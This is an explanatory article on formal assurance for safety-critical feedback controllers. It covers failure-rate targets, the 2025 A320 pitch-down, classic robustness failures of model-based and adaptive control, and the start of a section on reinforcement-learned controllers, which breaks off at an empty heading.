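# Safety-critical cyber-physical systems and why feedback controllers need formal assurance

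## Cyber-physical systems, feedback and safety-critical failure

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software. Sensors measure the process, a program turns the measurements into commands, and actuators (motors, valves, hydraulic jacks) carry out the commands. Airliners, anti-lock brakes, insulin pumps, chemical reactors and power grids work this way, at least in part. Such a system is safety-critical when a wrong command can kill, injure or cause great damage.

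Control theory, the mathematics behind these systems, grew out of the speed governors on nineteenth-century steam engines. Engineers have mostly used it to derive controllers from equations describing the physical process. Recently, they have also begun training neural networks as controllers, using recorded data or simulated trials. Formal assurance aims to prove, before people's lives depend on the system, that the controller and the physical process together will stay within stated limits.

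### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical process the *plant*. In cruise control, the plant is the car. Its *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how it will move. For a car on a straight road, speed alone is nearly enough; an aircraft needs at least its position, velocity, attitude and rates of rotation. A wheel-speed sensor measures the car's speed, the throttle is the actuator, and the *controller* is the rule that turns measured speed into a throttle command. A hill is a *disturbance*, an outside influence that the controller does not set.

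If a driver wedged the throttle at the setting that gives 100 km/h on the flat, the car would slow down on every climb, and nothing would correct its speed. Cruise control opens the throttle when the measured speed falls and eases it when the speed rises, so each command depends on the result of the last one. The controller and the plant (here, the car) act on each other and together form the *closed loop*.

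One equation is enough to show what closing the loop does:

dx/dt = ax + u

The state x is a single number, the plant's deviation from its target, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The command is u, and the constant a describes the plant. A car on a level road has a negative a because drag reduces deviations in its speed without any control. If a is positive, deviations grow unless the plant is controlled. This happens in some chemical reactors, where extra heat speeds up the reaction, which then releases more heat. With no control (u = 0), the solution is x(t) = x(0)·exp(at), and for a = 1 per second any deviation doubles about every 0.7 seconds.

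The simplest controller applies a correction u = −kx, proportional to the deviation, where the designer chooses the gain k. Substituting this into the equation gives dx/dt = (a − k)x, so x(t) = x(0)·exp((a − k)t). If k is greater than a, the exponent is negative and the deviation decays to zero from any starting point. If k equals a, the deviation stays constant, and if k is smaller, it still grows, but more slowly than before. The closed loop is therefore stable, meaning that x returns to zero, exactly when k exceeds a. With a = 1 and k = 3, less than 2% of the original deviation remains after two seconds.

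Stability here depends on a − k, so it is a property of the plant and controller together. Nobody knows a real plant exactly, so a designer needs at least an upper bound on a to be sure the system is stable.

### Why control software is a special case

A payroll program that crashes at midnight can run again at one o'clock and produce the same pay. A plant, however, keeps moving while its controller restarts, and in the example above a two-second outage lets a deviation grow more than sevenfold. Finding and correcting a fault afterwards is also a much poorer remedy here, because no one can reverse a collision or an overdose the way a bank can reverse a bad transaction.

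Timing becomes part of correctness, too. Suppose each command reaches the actuator τ seconds late, so that u(t) = −kx(t − τ). The arithmetic inside the controller is as right as it ever was. To find the delay at which the loop stops being stable, look for an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. Trying x = exp(iωt) gives iω = a − k·exp(−iωτ). The real part of that equation requires cos(ωτ) = a/k, and the imaginary part then gives ω = √(k² − a²). The critical delay is

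τ = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

With a = 1 and k = 3, the delay limit is about 0.44 seconds. If the delay is longer, the controller responds to a deviation that has already changed, and the swings get larger. A stronger controller tolerates less delay, with a limit of about 0.15 seconds for k = 10.

The loop also complicates testing because the controller's output changes the state of the plant, which in turn affects the controller's next input. Engineers therefore cannot test a new flight controller simply by replaying sensor recordings from an old one, the way they can test a spam filter on last year's mail, which the filter could not have affected. Once the new controller issues a different command, the aircraft would follow a different path, and the rest of the recording would no longer apply. Small errors can also compound through the loop, as each slightly wrong command leads to a slightly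 more unusual state.

### How rare a failure has to be

The label "safety-critical" is of little use without specifying how severe a failure would be and how often it can be tolerated. Early airworthiness codes prescribed parts, down to the guards on chain sprockets, rather than using such numbers. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) reports that this approach stopped working in the early 1960s with automatic landing systems, which had so many interfaces and dependencies that their safety was no longer obvious. Regulators began to set a target for the outcome and left the designer to show, by analysis and test, that the system met it.

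Aviation's best-known target limits each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident to one in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. A failure condition is a distinct way for an aircraft's systems to fail. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Vincent recounts that in the 1970s aircraft had about four accidents per million hours from all causes. If a tenth of those came from aircraft systems, systems caused four per ten million hours. Regulators wanted an improvement, so they set the objective at fewer than one per ten million. They then assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the objective among them. Less severe failure conditions may be more frequent, at roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour for hazardous ones, 10⁻⁵ for major ones and 10⁻³ for minor ones.

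The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also expresses the strictest figure in words, requiring a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". According to the definition reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024), this means that the failure is not expected to occur even once in the working life of all aeroplanes of one type. For the most common airliners, the wording and the figure only just agree, because a fleet of 12,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would reach a billion hours in about 28 years.

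Besides meeting the numerical requirement, the designer must assume that any single element, component or connection will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", in the European wording quoted by Sassofia (2024), and the aircraft must survive that failure. A designer therefore can't justify a fatal single failure by calculating that it will almost never happen. The American regulation contains the same requirement, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies it even to the structural parts of a system.

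Other industries sort their systems into integrity levels. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions in industry, has four. For a function that works continuously, level 1 permits between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 permits between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. For a function that acts only on rare demand, such as a valve that shuts a pipeline in an emergency, the standard limits the chance of failure per demand, from at most one in ten at level 1 to at most one in ten thousand at level 4.

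ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, grades hazards from A to D by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and whether the driver could still avert the accident. Uncommanded steering at motorway speed is typically graded D.

These failure rates make most sense for parts that break at random. Software doesn't wear out, and a faulty line gives the same wrong answer whenever it receives the same inputs. Standards therefore tie the level to how rigorously the software was developed, and certification depends largely on evidence of that rigour.

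### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people aboard, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without any command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). The dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigator BEA.

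JetBlue blamed one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, in a fault report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. On an A320, the ELACs take the signal from the pilot's sidestick or the autopilot and compute how far to move the elevators on the tail, which pitch the nose up and down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. No cable connects the sidestick to the elevators. Kammel and Philip (2025) explain in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* that the ELACs also help keep the aircraft inside its permitted range of flight. The ELAC is thus a controller in the strict sense, with the airframe as its plant.

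Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines covered ELAC B hardware running software standard L104. EASA and the FAA issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to return the affected computers to the earlier standard, L103+, before the aircraft's next flight. Aircraft could fly first only to reach a workshop, for up to three flight cycles without passengers.

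Regulators were concerned about outcomes much worse than a 100-foot drop. In the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). The directive covered 2,007 US-registered aircraft, of which the FAA expected about 550 to need the change. Worldwide, the recall affected around 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service, according to *Single Event Upset*, an account by the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC.

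According to the trade news service ch-aviation, the fix for most of the affected jets was essentially to reverse a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, though some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 jets were still waiting. If the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* is right, the update that airlines were removing was itself a safety measure, meant to protect against loss of control in flight.

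The suspected mechanism is a single event upset, in which one high-energy particle passes through a chip and flips a stored bit, corrupting the data without damaging the chip. According to SIDC, Airbus tested the candidate causes on a simulator with real aircraft computers and hydraulics attached, and could rule out every cause except this one. SIDC also points out that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause than the Sun. A strong solar storm arrived on 11 November, twelve days later.

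Official findings remain more cautious than the headlines. The NTSB calls a concern with the ELAC's software design a "possible contributing factor" and describes the investigation as ongoing. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, also calls a malfunction of the computer a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation.

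According to BEA's notice, the dive probably happened during a switchover from one ELAC to the other. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing the two companies allege JetBlue already knew of a fleet-wide glitch during switchovers. No court has tested that claim. The radiation and switchover explanations may be compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could have triggered the switchover. Radiation is the best-supported trigger so far, but it is still a hypothesis.

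If it is correct, the fault lay in an assumption that appears in no control equation. The law u = −kx works as designed only if the k in memory is the value the designer chose. In the usual format for storing such numbers, one bit holds the sign. If that bit flips in the running example, with a = 1 and k = 3, the controller computes u = +3x. The loop becomes dx/dt = 4x, and a deviation grows more than fiftyfold in a second. The proof that k = 3 stabilises the plant is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the controller now running, which has k = −3.

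Engineers have known about such upsets for decades and have standard defences. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes the main one, in which three channels do the same calculation and a voter discards the odd one out. Software can add another layer of protection. The Airbus A380's landing gear software, which Daniels helped develop, kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, and restored any copy that disagreed with the other two. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that lacked both this kind of protection and a second channel to cross-check it. He calls this a guess, and Airbus has published nothing to confirm it, but it would explain how a software update could expose an aircraft to a hardware fault.

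An older case, whose investigation is finished, supports the same conclusion. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. One of its three air-data units had been sending brief false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Australian investigators found that, with a very rare pattern of spikes, the flight-control software could treat the false values as valid and command the nose down. The unsafe assumption in this case concerned a sensor. Neither aircraft had a learned controller. Engineers had written the software by conventional methods, and regulators had approved both types for passenger service.

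Certification does not reliably catch such assumptions later, either. Investigators may reopen the original safety assessment after an accident. But four years before the JetBlue flight, Vincent observed that aviation had no systematic process for checking that that assessment's assumptions stay valid throughout an aircraft type's working life.

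## Why controllers computed from a model fail on complex plants

In the A320 and A330 cases, the doubtful assumptions were about a memory chip and a sensor. Controllers also depend on assumptions about the plant itself, which engineers make at the start, when they write equations for it.

### From equations to a controller

*Model-based synthesis* means computing a controller from equations that describe the plant. The engineer writes the equations, here dx/dt = ax + u, and states what the controller should achieve, either as an objective function to minimise or as a specification to meet. The engineer then solves for the controller, on paper for a small plant and with an optimisation program for a larger one.

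A popular cost adds up squared deviations and squared commands over all future time, ∫(qx² + u²)dt. The weight q sets how much a deviation matters compared with the effort of removing it. For the running example, the best controller of any kind turns out to be u = −kx with

k = a + √(a² + q)

With a = 1 and q = 3, this gives k = 3, the gain used so far without explanation. Control engineers call this controller a linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. Since k exceeds a for every positive q, the calculation that produces the controller also proves stability.

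A specification can require more than stability. For example, a car might have to reach a parking space while avoiding every obstacle on the way. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, call this model-based approach "correct-by-construction" because each step of the synthesis carries a formal guarantee. But the guarantee applies to the model's equations, and they object that accurate models are often unavailable. The models engineers do have either leave things out or are "too complex to be of any effective use". Their survey covers methods that replace the model with data, so they have some incentive to be pessimistic about models. Both problems are real, though, and the first is easy to produce in the running example.

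### A slow actuator

The equation dx/dt = ax + u assumes that the actuator delivers each command at once. A real valve or hydraulic jack takes time to move. The usual description is a lag T, the time the actuator needs to complete about 63% of a sudden change in the command. If u now stands for what the actuator delivers, and −kx for the command, then T·du/dt = −kx − u. Combining this with the plant equation gives solutions of the form exp(st), where s satisfies

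Ts² + (1 − aT)s + (k − a) = 0

Deviations die out exactly when all three coefficients are positive. The last coefficient gives the old condition, k > a. The middle one gives a new condition, aT < 1, which does not depend on k.

With a = 1 and T = 1.2 seconds, the middle coefficient is −0.2, so no gain stabilises the plant. At k = 3, the deviation swings with a period of about 4.9 seconds, and the swings double in size every 8.3 seconds. An engineer who trusted the lag-free model would probably turn up the gain. At k = 10, the period falls to 2.3 seconds, but the swings still double in size every 8.3 seconds.

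The controller failed because its model left out the lag. A designer who knows about the lag can stabilize the plant by adding a term to the command, −c·dx/dt, that opposes the rate of change. The middle coefficient then becomes 1 − aT + c, and the loop is stable for any c above 0.2, provided k is above a. This requires measuring the rate, which makes the loop more sensitive to sensor noise.

### Doyle's counterexample

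Engineers use margins to measure how wrong a model can be before the controller fails. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the loop's gain can differ from its designed value before the loop becomes unstable. The running example without lag has a large gain margin, since the gain can fall from 3 to just above 1 or rise without limit. Tu (2017) notes that LQR designs have guaranteed gain margins under some technical assumptions, however many states the plant has. In the standard result, the gain can drop by half or rise without limit.

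The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) has guaranteed stability margins only if the controller measures the whole state, which is rarely possible. Engineers usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and continually corrects it using the available measurements. Combining LQR with a Kalman filter gives a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which is optimal if the model and the assumed noise are right. Whether the margins survived adding the filter was an open question until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed, with a two-state example, that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

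The plant in that example is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

The controller receives only a measurement of x₁, with added noise of intensity 1. The disturbance w is noise of intensity σ. The objective function weights (x₁ + x₂)² by q and u² by 1. In the solution, both feedback gains equal f = 2 + √(4 + q) and both filter gains equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now let the actuator deliver m times the commanded effort, while the filter goes on assuming m = 1. The characteristic polynomial of the closed loop has degree four, and only its last two coefficients depend on m. The constant one is

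1 + (1 − m)df

and it must be positive for stability. Set both q and σ to 60. The square roots are then 8, both f and d equal 10, and df = 100. The constant coefficient reaches zero at m = 1.01, so an actuator just 1% stronger than the model assumed is enough to lose stability. In the other direction, a check of all the coefficients puts the limit near m = 0.93, or 7% too weak.

Larger values of q and σ shrink the margins further, even though designers had often raised these two parameters as an informal way to make a loop less sensitive. Smaller values don't help much, because df falls only to 16 as q and σ approach zero, which leaves an upward margin of only about 6%.

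Doyle concluded from this that LQG designers have to test the margins of each design, as their predecessors had done. He also suggested adding fictitious noise to the filter's model so that the filter relies on the model less. In this example, the margins come close to those of LQR if the noise enters at the actuator and is large enough. The original controller was optimal for the stated problem, but that problem did not account for error in m.

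### Controllers that tune themselves

If the designer doesn't know a parameter, the controller could perhaps find it while running. *Adaptive control* does this. In the running example, the gain grows for as long as any deviation remains, at the rate dk/dt = γx², where γ is a positive constant. Without lag or disturbances, this works for every value of a. The gain climbs past a, the deviation decays to zero, and the gain settles.

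A constant disturbance b, such as a steady wind, changes the equation to dx/dt = ax + u + b. The deviation now settles near b/(k − a) instead of zero, and the gain keeps rising, roughly as the cube root of time. In the model this is harmless, since any k above a is stable. But if commands also reach the actuator 0.1 seconds late, the delay formula from earlier gives a stability limit of about k = 15. With a = 1, γ = 1 and b = 1, the gain reaches this limit in about 15 minutes. With b = 0.1 it takes a hundred times as long, a little over a day, and an hour-long test would show only a small steady error.

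Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed that the leading adaptive algorithms of the time were vulnerable to dynamics missing from the plant model. The algorithms' stability proofs all assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between command and response. Any fast dynamics missing from the model change that number, so the proofs no longer apply.

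The simulations used a plant that the controller treated as first order, with transfer function 2/(s + 1), multiplied by 229/(s² + 30s + 229). The extra factor is well damped and about fifteen times faster than the modelled part, so most engineers would have been willing to ignore it. When the command included an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's response lags by half a cycle, the system became unstable. A slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second did no harm as part of the command, but a much smaller one at that frequency eventually caused instability when applied as a disturbance. The output seemed to settle while one of the controller's gains drifted, until the loop became unstable. Even a constant disturbance with a command of zero caused this failure. The time to failure varied with the inverse square of the disturbance, as in the small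 example above.

Rohrs and colleagues attribute the failure to the tuning rule, which multiplies two signals and integrates the product. If the two signals share a frequency, the product has a constant part, and its integral grows without limit. They advised against using the published algorithms unless engineers could guarantee stable control some other way, for instance by switching to a known stable backup.

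Karl Johan Åström, who co-invented one of these algorithms, replied in the same issue that with a constant command, many combinations of gains fit the data equally well, and a disturbance makes the gains drift from one combination to another. A command that varies at suitable frequencies prevents this drift. The controller can therefore monitor how informative its data are, and add small probing signals or stop adapting when the data are poor. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues had already granted that such excitation helps, but warned that the modelling error it protects against may be extremely small. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, later proposed stability margins that designers can calculate, though only for linear plants whose states are all measurable.

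An adaptive controller played a part in the fatal loss of an X-15 rocket plane on 15 November 1967. The controller, the MH-96, adjusted its own gains as air density changed. This is the only fatal aerospace accident to a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, according to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*.

Barshi, Statler and Orr describe the accident in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system, and the disturbance lasted almost three minutes. Major Michael Adams, the pilot, lost reliable control, drifted off heading and entered a spin near the top of the climb. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 went into a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that sustains itself, and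 drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft broke up under the resulting loads 17 seconds later.

A bad model was not the only cause of this accident. Nobody had required environmental tests of the wingtip experiment, ground controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked good, and disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented the limit cycle. But engineers knew that the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* reports that they had encountered actuator rate limits and structural resonance before the system flew. They considered the limit cycle "benign", as NASA (2015) put it, because they had judged it one subsystem at a time.

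### Bode's integral and the X-29

A better model would have helped in most of these cases. Some limits remain even with a perfect model, and synthesis software can hide them.

Suppose a disturbance oscillates at frequency ω. The *sensitivity* |S| is the size of the resulting deviation with feedback, divided by its size without feedback. Below 1 the controller helps, and above 1 it makes things worse. For a loop with one command and one measurement, S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the combined response of plant and controller. Hendrik Bode's integral, in the form that covers unstable plants, states that

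∫₀^∞ ln|S| dω = π·Σp

where the sum runs over the unstable growth rates p in the loop. It holds for every stabilising controller, provided L falls off fast enough at high frequencies. For a stable loop the right-hand side is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies comes with an equal worsening at others. An unstable plant adds a fixed surplus of worsening, which is π in the running example with a = 1.

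The lag-free model is wrong about high frequencies, which makes feedback look better than it is. With k = 3, the model gives |S|² = (ω² + 1)/(ω² + 4), which is below 1 at every frequency. No physical loop behaves like that. Even a very short actuator lag makes L fall off fast enough for Bode's integral to apply. The integral then jumps to π, so |S| must exceed 1 at some frequencies.

Stein (2003), one of Rohrs's co-authors, built *Respect the Unstable* around this integral, in a lecture delivered in 1989 and printed fourteen years later. On paper, a designer can spread the worsening thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. In practice, engineers know how a loop behaves only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and nearly all of the worsening has to fit below it. If the loop should perform well up to a frequency Ω₁, the lowest possible peak of |S| is about

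exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

Stein's main example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that first flew in 1984. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speed for efficiency, which left it highly unstable at subsonic speed. The growth rate reached 6 per second, so a pitch error doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compares controlling it to balancing a one-foot stick on a hand. The sensors, computers, hydraulics and flexing airframe limited the available bandwidth to about 40 radians per second. With Ω₁ = 3, the formula gives a peak of about 1.7.

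That was too high to meet the military specification, which required a phase margin of 45 degrees. Phase margin is the extra lag, measured as a fraction of a cycle, that a loop tolerates before it becomes unstable. Stein could get at most 35 degrees from an idealised design. Several teams had spent a long time searching for an acceptable controller with advanced synthesis tools, and arguing about who was doing it wrong, before they accepted that no such controller existed.

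The X-29 missed the required margin but flew after the programme relaxed the requirement. According to NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), technical experts had written letters warning that it was too unstable to fly. It completed 374 flights without incident, so missing a margin does not mean that an aircraft will crash.

Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked the analysis with detailed models of the aircraft. Grauer confirmed the figure of 40 radians per second but not Stein's explanation for it. The first structural vibrations began nearer 70, and the limit came from the actuators together with the control law, which had raised the bandwidth from about 25 to 40. This undercuts Stein's claim that the hardware alone fixes the available bandwidth. Grauer also applied the method to the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic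 aircraft. Estimates from the hardware alone were too optimistic, while the fitted curves gave more pessimistic results than the directly calculated margins. Grauer concludes that the integral is useful for insight but too imprecise for design.

Besides lagging, actuators are limited in how large their output can be and how fast it can change. If the command in the running example can't exceed 1 in either direction and a = 1, then any deviation larger than 1 grows whatever the controller does, because the plant pushes harder than the actuator can. Every unstable linear plant with limited actuators has deviations that no controller can correct, so a stability proof that ignores those limits holds only near the target.

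A prototype of Saab's Gripen fighter, which was about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989. Stein reports that the cause was an unstable oscillation in which the actuators saturated. Saab redesigned the control laws, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993. Saab then redesigned them again, this time successfully.

Stein interprets the 1986 Chernobyl accident in the same way. At low power the reactor was unstable, with a growth rate of only 1.5 to 2 per second, much lower than the X-29's. But the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods. When the power began to climb, the automatic controller inserted every available bank at full speed, but the response was too weak and too late.

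### Accurate models that are too large to use

The obvious way to fix an omission is to add the missing part to the model. Adding the actuator lag gave the plant two states instead of one, since the controller now has to track the actuator's behavior too. A sensor lag would add a third state, and a bending wing several more. Each addition makes the model more accurate but makes the third step of synthesis, solving for the controller, harder.

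The most general way to compute a controller from a model, described by Samari and colleagues, is to divide the state space into cells. For every cell and every command, a program works out which cells the plant could move to next. This produces a finite map that standard algorithms from computer science can search for a controller. A proven bound on the mismatch between the map and the plant lets engineers apply the result to the original plant. The computation and memory required grow exponentially with the number of state variables, which is known as the *curse of dimensionality*. With 100 cells per variable, a plant with four variables needs 10⁸ cells, which is manageable. A small drone has twelve variables, three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate, so it needs 10²⁴ cells. Storing a single byte for each would take a trillion terabytes.

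Coarser cells save memory but represent the plant less precisely, so the search can fail even when a good controller exists. A model with fewer states helps if someone can bound the error introduced by the reduction.

Hamilton–Jacobi methods treat the controller and the disturbance as opponents in a game. They compute a value V for each state, which is negative if the disturbance can force the plant into an unsafe region. Going backwards from a final time at which V is the signed distance to that region, it satisfies

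∂V/∂t + min{0, max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d)} = 0

where f gives the rate of change of the state and d is the disturbance. In one dimension the answer needs no computer. If the running plant has a = 1, commands up to 1 and disturbances up to 0.4, the controller can hold any deviation up to 0.6, and the worst disturbance can drive a larger one away. This is about the most precise answer anyone could want, since it separates the states that some controller can save from those that none can. In general, though, a program has to solve the equation on a grid, and standard solvers reach their limit at about five or six states.

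Sum-of-squares programming avoids the grid by searching for a polynomial whose values prove that the plant stays safe or stable. The proof requires showing that certain other polynomials are never negative. A program does this by writing each of them as a sum of squares, which means finding a matrix of unknown coefficients. For conditions of degree six, the matrix has 35 rows for four states, 455 for twelve and 23,426 for fifty. This growth is far slower than exponential, but the matrix for fifty states has about 274 million independent entries, well beyond what general-purpose solvers can handle.

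The search can also fail for a safe plant, because the right polynomial may have a higher degree, or may be non-negative without being a sum of squares. More generally, Samari and colleagues point out that an engineer who fails to find such a certificate can conclude nothing about the plant from that failure. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, add that control engineers typically still have to construct these certificates by hand.

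For some plants, the obstacle is theoretical. A *hybrid automaton* is a model with a finite set of modes, each with its own equations, and rules for jumping between them. A car with a gearbox is a simple example. The safety question is whether the model can ever reach an unsafe state. In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every hybrid automaton, even if each variable changes at a constant rate within each mode.

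The proof turns the automaton into a computer. A variable stores a whole number n as 2⁻ⁿ, so adding one means halving the variable, and the modes serve as program instructions. With two such counters, the automaton can run any program. Deciding whether it reaches a given mode is then equivalent to deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible. The construction needs unlimited precision, which no physical plant has. The theorem rules out a single tool that can decide every case, but many particular automata and some whole classes are easy to check.

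### Contact, turbulence and power grids

A robot hand turning a screwdriver touches it at several points. At each point, the finger may be clear of the surface, sticking to it or sliding along it, and the equations of motion differ in each case. Ten contact points give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, so the model is a large hybrid automaton whose modes can change many times a second. The model is also incomplete, because friction varies with wear, sweat and dust. A small error in when a finger touches can put the whole system into a different mode. A controller computed from this model therefore fails both because the model is so large and because it is inaccurate.

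Turbulent flow is a purer example of complexity because engineers know the equations. The difficulty is that the state is the velocity of the air at every point. By a standard estimate, the number of points a simulation needs grows as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which measures how strongly inertia outweighs viscosity. At a Reynolds number of one million, that is about 3 × 10¹³ points. Designers of flight controllers therefore use tables of forces, measured in wind tunnels or computed in advance, instead of a model that includes the motion of the air itself.

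Leaving details out of the model avoids this complexity and often works. For example, Stein estimates that for a two-foot control surface at 200 feet per second, the neglected airflow begins to matter at about 100 radians per second. The X-29's control loop ran out of bandwidth by 40 radians per second, well below that frequency.

The textbook model of a single power generator has only two states, the angle and speed of its rotor, but a grid with 1,000 generators has at least 2,000 states, and all of them interact. The equations also change whenever a line trips. Operators simulate a long list of single failures and keep enough reserve to survive each one, which is sensible but falls well short of checking every combination. A research project described by CPS-VO lists smart grids, autonomous cars and integrated medical devices among the systems with no known closed-form model. It proposes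 using data instead, but the amount of data required also grows rapidly with the size of the system.

### Why most control loops work anyway

Despite these problems, the great majority of control loops in service, including many in planes and refineries, work well with methods that are decades old.

*Robust control* deals with what a model omits by designing one controller for a whole family of plants. Suppose the engineer knows only that a lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and that the actuator lag T is at most 0.5 seconds. Then aT never exceeds 0.75, and k = 3 stabilises every plant in the family. More advanced versions do the same for unknown dynamics, given only a bound on their size at each frequency. Much of this theory was a response to results like Doyle's. The guarantee holds only if the bounds are correct. If the lag might be 1.2 seconds, the guarantee fails for every a above 0.83.

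*Model predictive control* deals with much of the complexity. At each step, a computer plans the best commands over a short horizon from the current state, applies the first one, measures again and makes a new plan. It solves the problem only for the state the plant is in, so it doesn't need a rule for all 10²⁴ cells. It can also account for actuator limits directly. Chemical plants have relied on it for decades, partly because their processes are often slow enough to leave minutes for each calculation. The controller still depends on its model, and many of its stability proofs assume that it measures the full state, so Doyle's warning applies again when the loop includes an estimator.

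The *PID controller*, by far the most common controller, is simpler than either. It adds three terms, which are proportional to the deviation, its integral and its rate of change. Technicians often tune it on the plant itself with hardly any model. On Doyle's plant, a PID controller with integral and derivative times of 0.4 seconds remains stable at any actual gain above a third of the designed value. It reacts more strongly to sensor noise than the optimal controller does, but most engineers would gladly accept that.

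Even the difficult aircraft used methods from this family. According to Grauer, the X-29 and the X-59 both have pitch control built around proportional and integral terms, whose gains change with flight condition. The X-59's engineers linearised its full nonlinear model at 1,303 combinations of speed, altitude, weight and configuration, which replaced one intractable problem with many small ones.

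Whether model-based synthesis fails depends largely on how quickly the plant diverges compared with the frequency up to which the loop's behavior can be predicted. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable growth rate. For the X-29, the ratio was less than seven. In the running example with a = 1, the loop would have to behave predictably up to 10 radians per second to meet this rule, but an actuator with a lag of 1.2 seconds starts to fall behind below 1 radian per second. Most industrial plants, such as tanks, ovens and pumps, are stable on their own or drift slowly, so a crude model is good enough.

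A controller computed from a model is also more likely to fail when disturbances can push the state beyond what the actuators can recover, as happened with the Gripen, or when the task can't be divided into small problems around known operating points. Cruise flight can be divided this way, but turning a screwdriver in a robot hand can't, because the contacts keep changing and there is no steady condition to linearise around. Walking over rubble and driving through dense traffic are hard for similar reasons. Engineers train a controller instead of computing one mostly for tasks like these.

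## How controllers are learned and where they fail

A learned controller is usually a neural network, a formula that computes a command from measurements using thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers mainly set the parameters either by letting a program improve them through trial and error, usually in a simulator, or by fitting them to the commands of a controller that already works.

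### Trial and error in a simulator

*Reinforcement learning* is the usual name for this kind of trial and error. It needs a *reward*, a number that scores each trial. In the running example, the only parameter to learn is the gain k, and the reward is the negative of the cost used earlier, ∫(3x² + u²)dt. The training program is not given the value of a, and can only run the plant and measure the cost.

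From a starting deviation of 1, a gain of 2 gives a cost of 3.50 and a gain of 2.1 gives a cost of 3.37. The cost therefore falls by about 1.3 per unit of gain, and the program raises the gain k by that amount, from 2 to 3.3. In a second pair of trials near 3.3, the cost rises slightly with k, so the program lowers k to about 3.2. After further rounds, k settles close to 3, the gain that the LQR calculation gave, without the program using the plant's equation at any step.

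A network has too many parameters to vary one at a time. Instead, the program adds some randomness to the commands and, after each trial, changes all the parameters θ together by a rule such as

Δθ = α(R − b)·∇ log π(u|x)

Here π(u|x) is the probability that the network issues command u in state x, R is the reward that followed, b is the typical reward from that state, and α sets the step size. The update makes a command more likely in that state if it led to more reward than usual, and less likely if it led to less. Training can take many millions of commands, and early trials often end in a crash, so engineers prefer to run them in simulation.

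Learning in a simulator still requires a model of the plant, because the simulator is one. But reinforcement learning only has to run the model forwards, whereas synthesis has to solve its equations for a controller. The simulator can therefore include changing contacts, wind-tunnel tables or old code that no one could turn into a closed-form equation.

### When the simulator is wrong

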